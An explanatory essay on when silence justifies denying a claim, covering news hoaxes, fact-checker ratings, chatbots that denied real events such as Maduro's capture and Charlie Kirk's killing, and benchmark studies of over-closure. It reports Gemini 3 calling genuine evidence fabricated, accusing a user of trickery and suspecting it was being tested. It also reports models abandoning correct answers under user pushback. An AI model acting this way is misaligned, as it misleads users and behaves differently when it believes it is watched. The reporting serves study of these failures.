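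That explanation is plausible, but the company looked for these patterns after it knew the event was a hoax. It also studied only one hoax, and compared part of the data with discussion of a newly discovered software flaw, which is very different from an explosion. An agent could reasonably check whether anyone has contacted the emergency services, but this analysis doesn't measure how often people in real disasters fail to contact them on Twitter.

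Duval Arthur, the parish's emergency director, took about an hour to contact the plant and establish that there had been no release. He told St. Mary Now that the report had looked like a hoax "right off the bat", but he still checked. The plant's owner issued a denial the same day, titled *Statement on Hoax Regarding Toxic Gas Release*. Fedrigon (2014) wrote in it that there had been no release, explosion "or any other incident" and that the company had contacted law enforcement. The police warned that they would arrest anyone who attempted such a hoax.

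A missing cause can raise doubt, just as a missing effect can. On another occasion, phones in the parish received a false tsunami alert. Brady Borel, who worked at a local radio station, was worried at first, but he knew that an earthquake usually comes before a tsunami warning. He told St. Mary Now that he soon doubted the alert because it had reached him from only one source (*False tsunami alert sent to some people in St. Mary*).

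### A picture of the Pentagon, May 2023

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. Stock prices dipped briefly and news outlets outside the United States repeated the story, according to West Hawaii Today (2023). Alt News found that one of these outlets, the Indian broadcaster Zee News, ran a video report and later removed it. An agent looking for any second outlet could therefore have found one, even though that outlet had no independent evidence.

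Nick Waters, an analyst at the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, wrote in a tweet quoted by Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2023), "There's also no other images, videos or people posting as first hand witnesses." In an interview reported by VERIFY, he said that a bomb in Washington would produce "scores and scores of pictures" from different angles, along with posts from witnesses. Dawn's *Fact check* (2023) also noted the lack of official reports and of other images from local people.

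Waters could argue this way because the Pentagon is in a busy area. But image generators have improved since 2023, and a hoaxer could now produce pictures of the same explosion from several angles. Looking for more pictures is therefore less reliable than it was, although an announcement on the fire department's own account is still hard to fake.

Waters also had positive evidence that the picture was fake. The front of the building looked wrong, and a fence merged into the crowd barriers. Shortly before 10:30 a.m., the Arlington County Fire Department announced that there was no explosion at or near the Pentagon. This was within 20 minutes of a tweet spreading the claim, according to a news story that PolitiFact cites. The defects made the picture worthless as evidence of an explosion, and the fire department's statement showed that none had happened.

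### Checking a name against a list

Sometimes an investigator can check a claim against a complete list. After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025, pro-Kremlin sources claimed that he had been on Myrotvorets, a database of supposed enemies of Ukraine. According to the Google AI summary they cited, Myrotvorets had added him in 2024. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reports that a search of the database for his name found nothing.

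Finding no entry in the database is much stronger evidence than finding no news coverage, because the claim is about what the database contains and the investigator can check that directly. If the search function covers every entry and the investigator tries the Russian and Ukrainian spellings of the name as well as the English one, an empty result shows that Kirk is not on the list now.

The claim, however, was that Kirk had been on the list before his death. A search made afterwards can't rule out that someone had removed his entry. An investigator could check for a removal using archived copies of the database or a record of its deletions, if they exist. Without them, NewsGuard's search establishes with certainty only that Kirk wasn't listed on the day of the search. It is still good evidence about earlier dates, as long as Myrotvorets rarely removes people.

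### "False", "no evidence" and "unproven"

Fact-checkers have to turn such evidence into a short verdict. On the Kirk claim, NewsGuard wrote both that there was "no evidence" he was ever on the list and that the AI summary had "falsely" said he was. The first wording describes the result of an investigation and the second is a claim about the list itself, but readers could easily take them to mean the same thing.

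Fact-checkers could easily justify calling the reported Pentagon explosion false because the fire department had denied it. PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", which it uses for claims that are ridiculous as well as inaccurate. Snopes, another fact-checking site, has a separate rating, "Unproven", for claims that have little or no supporting evidence but that it can't definitively show to be false.

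The choice is harder when a site has no such middle rating. In the summer of 2012, Senator Harry Reid said an unnamed investor had told him that Mitt Romney, then running for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. Romney had not published his tax returns for most of those years, but PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire" because Reid had made an extreme accusation without solid evidence.

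Critics object that ratings like this treat a lack of proof as disproof. Fact-checkers reply that the burden of proof is on the person making a factual claim. They also point out that proving a negative can be impossible, so if a bad rating required disproof, a politician could avoid one by making accusations that nobody can check.

That reply justifies criticising Reid, but it doesn't establish whether Romney paid his taxes. In September 2012, Romney released a letter from his accountants stating that he had paid federal income tax in every year from 1990 to 2009. An agent asked in August whether Reid's claim was true should have answered "unconfirmed", and would have had no positive evidence that it was false until the letter came out.

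## Why have chatbots denied events that really happened?

Chatbots have denied events that the White House and major newspapers had already confirmed. When PolitiFact gave its lowest rating to Harry Reid's claim, that claim was at least unproven.

A chatbot may deny a real event because it doesn't search and treats its memory as a complete record of the world. It may also search and find nothing because the tool missed the coverage, or find reports and dismiss them as too implausible. Corroboration is missing in the strict sense only when a search finds nothing, and the best-known denials seem mostly to have other causes. Even in those cases, the chatbots often wrote that no credible source had reported the event.

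### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. Hours later, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, quotes their answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a search engine built around a chatbot, answered that no "credible reporting or official records" supported the question's premise. It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

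Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT also suggested reasons the user might be confused, such as "sensational headlines". He adds that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake. He had told Wired that language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past" because they know only what was in their training data.

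The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, so the capture's absence from its training data was not evidence that it hadn't happened. It was reasonable to treat such a capture as unlikely, but the question itself should have raised the estimate. Suppose the chance of a capture since the cutoff was initially put at one in 1,000. People seldom ask about a president's capture as though it had happened if it hadn't, so such a question might be 200 times more likely after a real capture. That would raise the probability to about 17%, which is high enough to justify searching or, if no search is possible, answering "unconfirmed".

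### The decision whether to search

The Tow Center concluded that the models' knowledge cutoff wasn't the real problem, although Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with one. When the Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The system had been able to search all along, but it did so inconsistently.

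The retest is good evidence that a search could fix the error. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT's decisions varied from one query to the next, because OpenAI may have changed something in between. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading the news, and OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem.

Chatbots don't search for every question because searching costs money and slows the answer. An automated system, often called a router, selects tools based on the question's wording and context. Companies don't disclose how their routers work. The choice is difficult because it depends on whether the world has changed since the model was trained, which often can't be determined without searching. For example, "Is Maduro still president?" seems answerable from the model's memory, and an answer from memory would still have been correct on 2 January.

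Perplexity gave Wired a different explanation. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the answer, which may then have relied on old data. If the startling content of the question triggered the flag, this is a bad way to save computing power, because the most surprising true events would look the most like fraud and be checked the least. It is also unclear from Dwyer's account whether Perplexity searched poorly or did not search at all, and a user could not have told which from the answer.

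Wired reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objects that users can't see how a router has handled their question, and that companies advertise live search as the remedy for old training data. CJR calls it "a product defect" if a chatbot then fails to search when asked a plain question about current events.

Searching doesn't always solve the problem. Also on 5 January, Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked chatbots whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture, but presented them as speculative and rejected the premise.

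A chatbot's instructions may also affect how much it relies on memory. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the default instructions that two companies publish. Anthropic's instructions tell Claude when its training data end, that it "often can't know either way" about later events, and that it should direct the user to web search. A November 2025 version of the instructions for Grok, the chatbot built into X, included the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." But Grok 4's training data ended in November 2024. A model that took that line literally would treat any event it didn't remember as one that hadn't happened. Suzgun and colleagues don't claim that the instructions caused any difference in accuracy, since the products also differ in training data, search tools and much else.

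### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release and forgot to switch on its search tool. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that the year was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google results, it called them fabricated and listed supposed signs that AI had produced them. Once he switched search on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

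Gemini 3 had some reason to be careful. All the articles and screenshots came from Karpathy, so they were not independent corroboration, and a model without tools cannot check whether a screenshot is real. This was a good reason to say it couldn't verify them, but not to call them fakes. If the material was genuine, Gemini 3 was also wrong about the signs of manipulation it listed.

Gemini 3 Pro's larger mistake was in its prior for the current date. Companies take months to turn a trained model into a product. The five leading models that Suzgun and colleagues tested each came out roughly eight to eleven months after their knowledge cutoffs, and people use a model for many months after its release. Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff was January 2025, so before seeing any evidence, it should have assigned most of the probability to late 2025 or later, and very little to 2024.

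The same problem had appeared in an earlier model. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the model's reasoning blamed dates in 2025 on a faulty clock in the user's computer. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

Search doesn't entirely remove a model's doubt either. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its written reasoning described the real news results as "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the vice president hosting an episode of Charlie Kirk's show, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" in its reasoning and suggested that somebody was testing it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and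 Contaminated* reports that the model often assumes it is in a test when it isn't.

One plausible cause is that models learn to associate dates after their training cutoff with invented material, because nearly everything in their training data about those dates is a forecast or fiction. Developers also test models with made-up scenarios, so a model has some reason to suspect that a reported event is invented. But even a modest suspicion can cancel very strong evidence. Suppose the prior probability of Maduro's capture is one in 1,000, and a search returns reports from many major news organisations. If such results would be almost certain after a real capture but have only a one-in-100,000 chance of appearing without one, the probability of a capture rises to 99%. If the model instead thinks there is a 10% chance that a tester would stage such results for a capture that never happened, the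 probability rises only to 1%.

More articles would hardly help, because a tester who can stage ten can also stage fifty. A blind search tool has the opposite problem, since it finds no articles even when the event happened.

jefftk found that Gemini 3 Pro nearly always reached a reasonable answer despite this, though it wasted a lot of effort on the way. In the Charlie Kirk example, its reasoning ended with a plan to answer as though the search results described current reality. This is sensible because a wrong "no" can mislead a real user, while answering a tester from the supplied pages normally does no harm.

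### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, and users on X tagged Grok to ask about videos of the shooting. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* quotes a reply in which Grok wrote that effects made it look as if Kirk had been shot mid-sentence, and that he was "fine and active as ever". CBS News identified a dozen posts from the following day in which Grok wrote that Kirk was alive. In other posts, Grok called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax" or wrote that reports of his death "remain conflicting".

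Grok's answers were also inconsistent. According to Futurism, it corrected itself at one point and wrote that official statements had confirmed Kirk's death. By the next morning it was again telling a user that he was alive, that "no credible reports confirm his death", and that Fox, CNN and the New York Times "show no such event". Engadget found that by that morning Grok seemed to accept that Kirk was dead, though it still mentioned an "unrelated" meme video.

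The "no credible reports" answer has the form of an argument from silence. Grok named sources that would certainly cover the killing of a famous activist and stated that they had nothing. This was untrue, and the New York Times was already reporting on the false rumours that followed the killing. If those sources really had reported nothing, that would have been excellent evidence that Kirk was alive. Grok may have failed to search, searched badly or made up the result, so an agent that reads such a statement from another AI system should ask for the queries and results before treating it as evidence.

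In at least one case, a chatbot clearly had reports of the event it denied. Grok noted that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed Charlie Kirk's death, but still described it as a "meme" and apparent satire. Perplexity's bot on X similarly called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on Kirk's death was a fabrication, according to CBS News. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that NewsGuard also found the Perplexity bot saying that nobody had shot Kirk and that he was "still alive".

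One Perplexity spokesperson told CBS News that the company "never claims to be 100% accurate". Another said that the bot lacked improvements the company had made to its other products. Perplexity then removed the bot from X. X did not reply to questions from CBS News, so there is no official explanation for Grok's answers.

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, suggested to CBS News that a chatbot might pick up doubts about a death if enough people were expressing them online. That would fit Grok, whose training data include posts on X, where some users were claiming that the shooting was staged. Such claims are poor evidence because people make them after almost any shocking event, real or not.

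NewsGuard had offered a broader explanation the week before, after auditing how ten leading chatbots handled false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as companies added live search. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, though the chatbots also debunked more of the claims. The audit didn't measure how often chatbots deny true events. But a chatbot that no longer declines to answer is likely to repeat more false claims and deny more true ones in the first hours after an event, when "unconfirmed" is often the only justified verdict.

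### How often does a search miss real news?

None of these incidents is a clear case of a chatbot that searched properly and found nothing. The best evidence on such cases comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who tested six chatbots with web search switched on from 9 to 22 February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, about details in news stories that the BBC had published the same day, in six languages. The table gives the share of correct answers.

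| Chatbot | All six languages | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% |

The multiple-choice format inflates the chatbots' accuracy. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. The results still show that chatbots with search can usually find same-day news. When the researchers switched search off for the American and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from about one to about twelve per day, out of 25 questions.

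Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot found no relevant material or not enough of it. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the same topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. Together, these retrieval problems account for 71.5% of the errors.

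A chatbot could deny an event if its search finds nothing, but it rarely would if it finds the wrong article, since it would still see that something had happened. Failed searches led to 581 wrong answers out of 12,600, but chatbots can still pick the right option without finding anything, as they did about 57% of the time when they had no search. If they were right as often after a failed search, the 581 wrong answers would imply roughly 1,350 failed searches, or 11% of the total.

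On that estimate, the detection probability for a detail in a published BBC story is about 89%. With a false confirmation rate of 2%, silence would divide the odds by about nine. The detection probability should be higher for the bare fact that a major event happened, since any article about the event would confirm it, and lower for stories that only a small outlet carries. For the protest in the remote town, it would be at most about 24%, because the chance of coverage is only 27%.

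In a further 8.2% of errors, the chatbot found evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the suspicion of real news in its reasoning.

### Languages and blocked websites

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. The chatbots wrote Hindi fluently, so Suzgun and colleagues mostly blame the search tools. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. They often failed on village-level incidents and local administration, which English-language media rarely cover. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which are harder to find in any language. The researchers also sent every query from the United States, which may have made English pages rank higher in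 the results.

An agent that finds nothing about a flood in an Indian village should therefore assume a much lower d than for a flood in Ohio. Searching in Hindi helps, but the agent also has to check that the results are in Hindi, because a search tool may return English pages for a Hindi query.

Some news sites also keep AI companies out. They can do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers (programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies) may not read. The BBC uses one to restrict AI crawlers and has threatened Perplexity with legal action. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues think these differences reflect how far each company respects such restrictions as much as how well its product searches. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank,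 which found no BBC articles among the sources for ChatGPT's answers about UK news.

Blocking did little harm in this test because other outlets had reported the same facts. GPT-5 and Claude got 85% and 90% of the questions right with hardly any BBC pages. A local story may have no other coverage. If only one newspaper sent a reporter to the protest and that newspaper blocks the agent's crawler, the detection probability is close to zero, even though anyone with a browser could read the article. The agent could usually discover the block by searching for other stories from the same newspaper.

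A search engine also can't return a new article until it has found and indexed it. The BBC stories were typically up to a day old, so the study doesn't measure how well chatbots find something published ten minutes ago. An agent can measure the indexing delay by opening a local newspaper's front page, noting when each story appeared and searching for the headlines in turn. If the tool returns only stories more than an hour old, finding no report of an event from the last hour is very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

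### Accepting events that never happened

A chatbot that believed whatever users told it would not deny real events, but it would accept false claims. Suzgun and colleagues also tested for this failure by changing one fact in each of 100 questions about real American and Canadian news. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article attributed its figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform. The chatbots could choose "Insufficient information to answer".

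| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | About 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four chatbots had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots took the user's version of events as fact and then looked for information that fitted it. A search built around a false detail tends to return pages close to that detail, which the model can mistake for confirmation. The researchers call these results suggestive because they come from four days of English-language questions they had designed to mislead.

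Users can also talk a chatbot out of a correct answer. *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all fifteen models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. These models gave too little weight to whether the user had offered good evidence, as Gemini 3 did when it refused to give way to Karpathy even though he was right.

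Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation when it asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles correcting the same material. By contrast, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

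### Have newer chatbots stopped doing this?

Chatbots continued to deny real events in 2026. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT rejected Maduro's capture. This is one person's experience, but the post appeared in April, three months after the capture, when a delay in reporting or indexing could no longer explain the error. The same year, after an attack on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, Grok linked genuine footage of the aftermath to a 2014 attack on a school in Pakistan, so anyone who believed it would have dismissed real evidence of the Minab attack. DW pointed out that video from 2014 looks entirely different.

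Chatbots still give outdated information on less dramatic subjects. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots before the US elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

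Companies have released several generations of models since Grok denied Kirk's death, and the high scores on same-day news suggest that chatbots that search now usually confirm major events. These incidents can't be used to estimate how often chatbots still deny real events, because people share the failures and ignore the correct answers. Measuring the rate requires controlled tests in which researchers know which conclusion the search results justify.

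## Can language models tell when silence justifies a "no"?

A controlled test needs a rule for which answer a failed search justifies. The standard rule in automated fact-checking is to label each claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it, or lacking enough information either way. If a search finds nothing about a claim, the claim always gets the last label, however thorough the search was.

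### A rule that silence never refutes

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, then checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia and other reference sites. Its instructions include the sentence "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." The model must answer "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention something, and may answer "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts the claim.

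The instructions give the example of a claim that a school was founded in 1920. A source that dates the school to 1850 refutes the claim, but a source that mentions only its location in Paris and its art courses is insufficient. If the checker answers "refuted" but gives a reason such as "does not mention", a program then changes the verdict to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

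The rule stops a checker from counting gaps in Wikipedia as mistakes in an article. Some earlier checkers had only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so they couldn't tell a gap from a mistake. Even with the rule, the two are hard to tell apart. A human expert who reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones but only 82% of the "refuted" ones.

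The drawback of the rule is that it ignores strong silences as well as weak ones. Suppose an article says that a physicist won a Nobel Prize, but the physicist's long Wikipedia biography doesn't mention it. If 99 in 100 such biographies of real laureates would mention the prize, the silence lowers a 50% estimate that the physicist won to about 1%, but the checker must still answer "insufficient".

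In the main result, the checker found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable in GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the shortfall comes from unverifiable claims rather than false ones. But the rule partly guarantees that conclusion, because writers of reference works seldom deny things that nobody has claimed. An invented battle or prize will usually count as unverifiable, so 1.2% is better read as a minimum for the share of false claims.

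Razniewski had earlier surveyed ways of marking parts of a database as complete, which would let a checker treat a fact's absence from those parts as a "no". The LLMpedia rule makes no exception for parts marked complete.

### A test that changes only the record's coverage

Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA to test whether models can make that exception. The model reads a question and a record that doesn't contain the item the question asks about, then answers either "certified negative", meaning a justified "no", or "unknown".

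As with the conference index, a "no" is correct only if the record is complete and covers the whole question. In Min and colleagues' notation, the second condition is S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence.

The main part of the test has 2,500 pairs of invented examples about student records, grant rules, drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how the record is described. In one pair, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the record lists three titles without that phrase. One version calls the list the "master index" of the proceedings, so the right answer is "no". The other calls it the "highlights digest", so the right answer is "unknown".

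In half the pairs, the version that calls for "unknown" is a partial record. In the other half, it is a record that is complete for the wrong scope. The descriptions also vary in how openly they convey coverage:

| Wording | How the text conveys coverage |
|---|---|
| Explicit | "This is the complete list" |
| Paraphrased | "The official registry of all" items of some type |
| Implicit | Only the type of source, such as "master index" or "highlights digest" |
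| Misleading | A prominent mention of a complete source that doesn't establish that the evidence shown covers the question |

Min and colleagues report how often a model answers "no" when the correct answer is "unknown" (over-closing) and how often it answers "unknown" when the correct answer is "no" (under-closing). They also count the pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the questions right but none of the pairs, while one that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs.

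### What instructions changed

Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, two small models that anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered under seven sets of instructions. The table gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
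| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Written comparison of scopes | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| Written comparison, with reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

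Without being told the rule, all three models wrongly concluded "no" from silence more often than they missed a justified "no". Qwen got 43% of the pairs right, Haiku 48%, and Gemma 23%, which is slightly worse than random guessing. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the scores to 68% for Qwen, 80% for Haiku and 71% for Gemma.

The other instructions often reduced one type of error but increased the opposite type. Telling Qwen to recheck its answers lowered its over-closure from 27% to 9% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 42%. The same instruction made Gemma over-close more, so a developer who tunes a prompt on one model can't assume it will help another.

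For the written comparison, the model had to describe the scope of the question, describe what the evidence covered, and then judge whether the evidence covered the question. Min and colleagues could therefore see which step first went wrong in each incorrect answer. Most often it was the description of the evidence, which accounted for 45% to 72% of the errors, depending on the model.

### "Highlights digest" and "master index"

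Most of the remaining errors came from partial records that the text didn't openly describe as partial. The next table shows the share of pairs each model got right with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, counting only pairs that contrast a complete record with a partial one.

| Wording | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Paraphrased | 97% | 99% | 99% |
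| Implicit | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| Misleading | 33% | 76% | 62% |

The models had almost no trouble when the text stated how complete the record was. With implicit wording, they still answered at least 92% of the complete records correctly, but they also answered "no" for most of the partial ones. Haiku answered "unknown" for only 22% of the partial records, Qwen for 16% and Gemma for 7%. When given the rule but no reasoning, Gemma answered "no" every time. No model got more than 18% of the implicit pairs right with any of the seven sets of instructions.

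The wording of the labels could explain part of this. The four partial sources were called an "activity feed", an "update bulletin", a "highlights digest" and a "briefing summary", and a reader could reasonably think that an activity feed lists all activity. But a highlights digest is clearly selective, and Haiku still answered "unknown" in only 30% of the cases that used one, its best result for any of the four. Ambiguous labels therefore can't explain most of the failure.

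Judging a source by its type means estimating its detection probability, the chance that it would list a matching paper if one existed. A master index would almost certainly list the paper, while a highlights digest might list one paper in ten. The models treated the two sources nearly the same, although a paper's absence from the digest should barely lower the estimated probability that it exists.

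This matters because an ordinary search tool also returns a partial list, its five or ten best matches, usually without a warning that it has left others out. The results for explicit wording suggest that attaching such a warning to every list would be an easy improvement.

Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy when the text mentioned a complete source that didn't settle the question. On these partial records, adding reasoning to the written comparison lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points for Qwen and 37 for Haiku, but raised it by 20 for Gemma. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to build an argument around the word "complete", though the experiment doesn't establish that this is the cause.

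### Conference papers and drug labels

Invented records might be unusually hard to interpret, so Min and colleagues also made 533 sets of questions from real documents. About half use paper titles from language technology conferences, and the rest use official American drug labels. Each question is about an exact phrase, and in each set the model sees three extracts that don't contain that phrase.

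One question is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". Reading the whole section without finding the phrase justifies a "no". Reading only the subsection on raised blood pressure doesn't, because the phrase could be in another subsection. Reading only the summary at the front of the label doesn't either, because the summary carries a notice that it leaves out some of the information needed to use the drug safely.

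Despite that notice, Haiku answered "no" from the front summaries 81% of the time without the rule and 80% with it. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to 15%.

For the conferences, the complete evidence was every title from two official collections. The narrower evidence was every title from just one of them, and the partial evidence was a selection from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" as follows:

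| Evidence shown | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All titles from one of the two collections | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Some titles from both collections | 66.5% | 27.8% | 3.4% |

The models could tell that one collection wasn't two, but they were much worse at noticing that a list of titles was only a selection. They showed the same weakness with the invented records.

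With the rule but no reasoning, Qwen made the opposite error. It answered "unknown" to every question about the conferences, even when it had the complete list. Its perfect score for avoiding over-closure therefore doesn't show that it could tell when silence justified a "no".

### What these scores leave open

CROWN-QA measures whether a "no" is justified, not whether it is true. Few papers have any particular three-word phrase in their titles. If the chance of a match was 1% before checking a partial list, it is still at most about 1% after finding no match there, so a person who answered "no" would nearly always be right. The models still failed the task, because the instructions ask whether the absence justifies a "no". But some of their errors would not harm a user who wanted only the most likely answer.

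The test also doesn't accept probabilities as answers. A model that estimated a 1% chance of a matching paper and one that estimated a 40% chance would both have to choose between "no" and "unknown".

The three models are also small, and their results may not carry over to larger ones. Joren, Zhang and colleagues studied a related skill in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They asked whether retrieved documents contained enough to answer a question, and sorted the models' responses into correct answers, abstentions and invented answers. According to a summary in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), small models abstained or made mistakes even when the documents were sufficient, while large models tended to answer when they should have abstained.

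The larger models were the ones that answered too readily, which is a reason not to assume that size alone prevents over-closure. But the large models of 2024 were far weaker than the best current ones, so that result is little evidence of how often the current ones would make the same mistake.

### An asteroid and a steel bar

The same system can draw a good conclusion from one failed search and a bad one from another. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that labels short news videos as real or fake. One checker, running on GPT-4o, examines the video. Another searches the web for evidence and reads the top five results for each query. A small model trained on labelled videos then combines their findings.

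One TikTok video claimed that an asteroid had struck the Moon. The search checker tried three queries and found only articles about possible future impacts. It concluded that there were no credible reports of the event and correctly labelled the video fake.

A Chinese video reported that a man had fallen at a building site and that a steel bar had gone in at his armpit and out through the back of his head. Rescuers had saved him. The search checker again found no matching credible news. It cited the "lack of mainstream media coverage" and labelled the video fake, although the accident had happened.

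Luo and colleagues attribute the error in the second case to treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That description also fits the first case, where the conclusion was right. The cases differ in detection probability, the chance that a search would find a report if the event had happened. Astronomers and news agencies around the world would report a large impact on the Moon, so a search might have a 99% chance of finding a report. Finding nothing would then lower a 50% estimate that the impact happened to about 1%. An accident to one worker might appear only in a local paper. If a search had a 10% chance of finding that report, finding nothing would lower a 50% estimate only to about 47%.

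The queries lowered that chance further because they were phrases such as "Construction Site Rebar Accident News", with no place, date or name. A component meant to improve weak queries left them unchanged. Luo and colleagues suggest that the region may have had little coverage in English, that local outlets may have used different words, and that the limit on publication dates may have excluded useful pages. They also note that the checker stopped too early, after rating its evidence as sufficient.

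The checker that examined the video made the problem worse because it rated the accident "highly improbable". That is a reasonable initial estimate for a strange injury, but strange injuries do occur, and people who film them are more likely to post the video than people who film ordinary ones. Both checkers returned "fake", so the final model had no contrary result to weigh.

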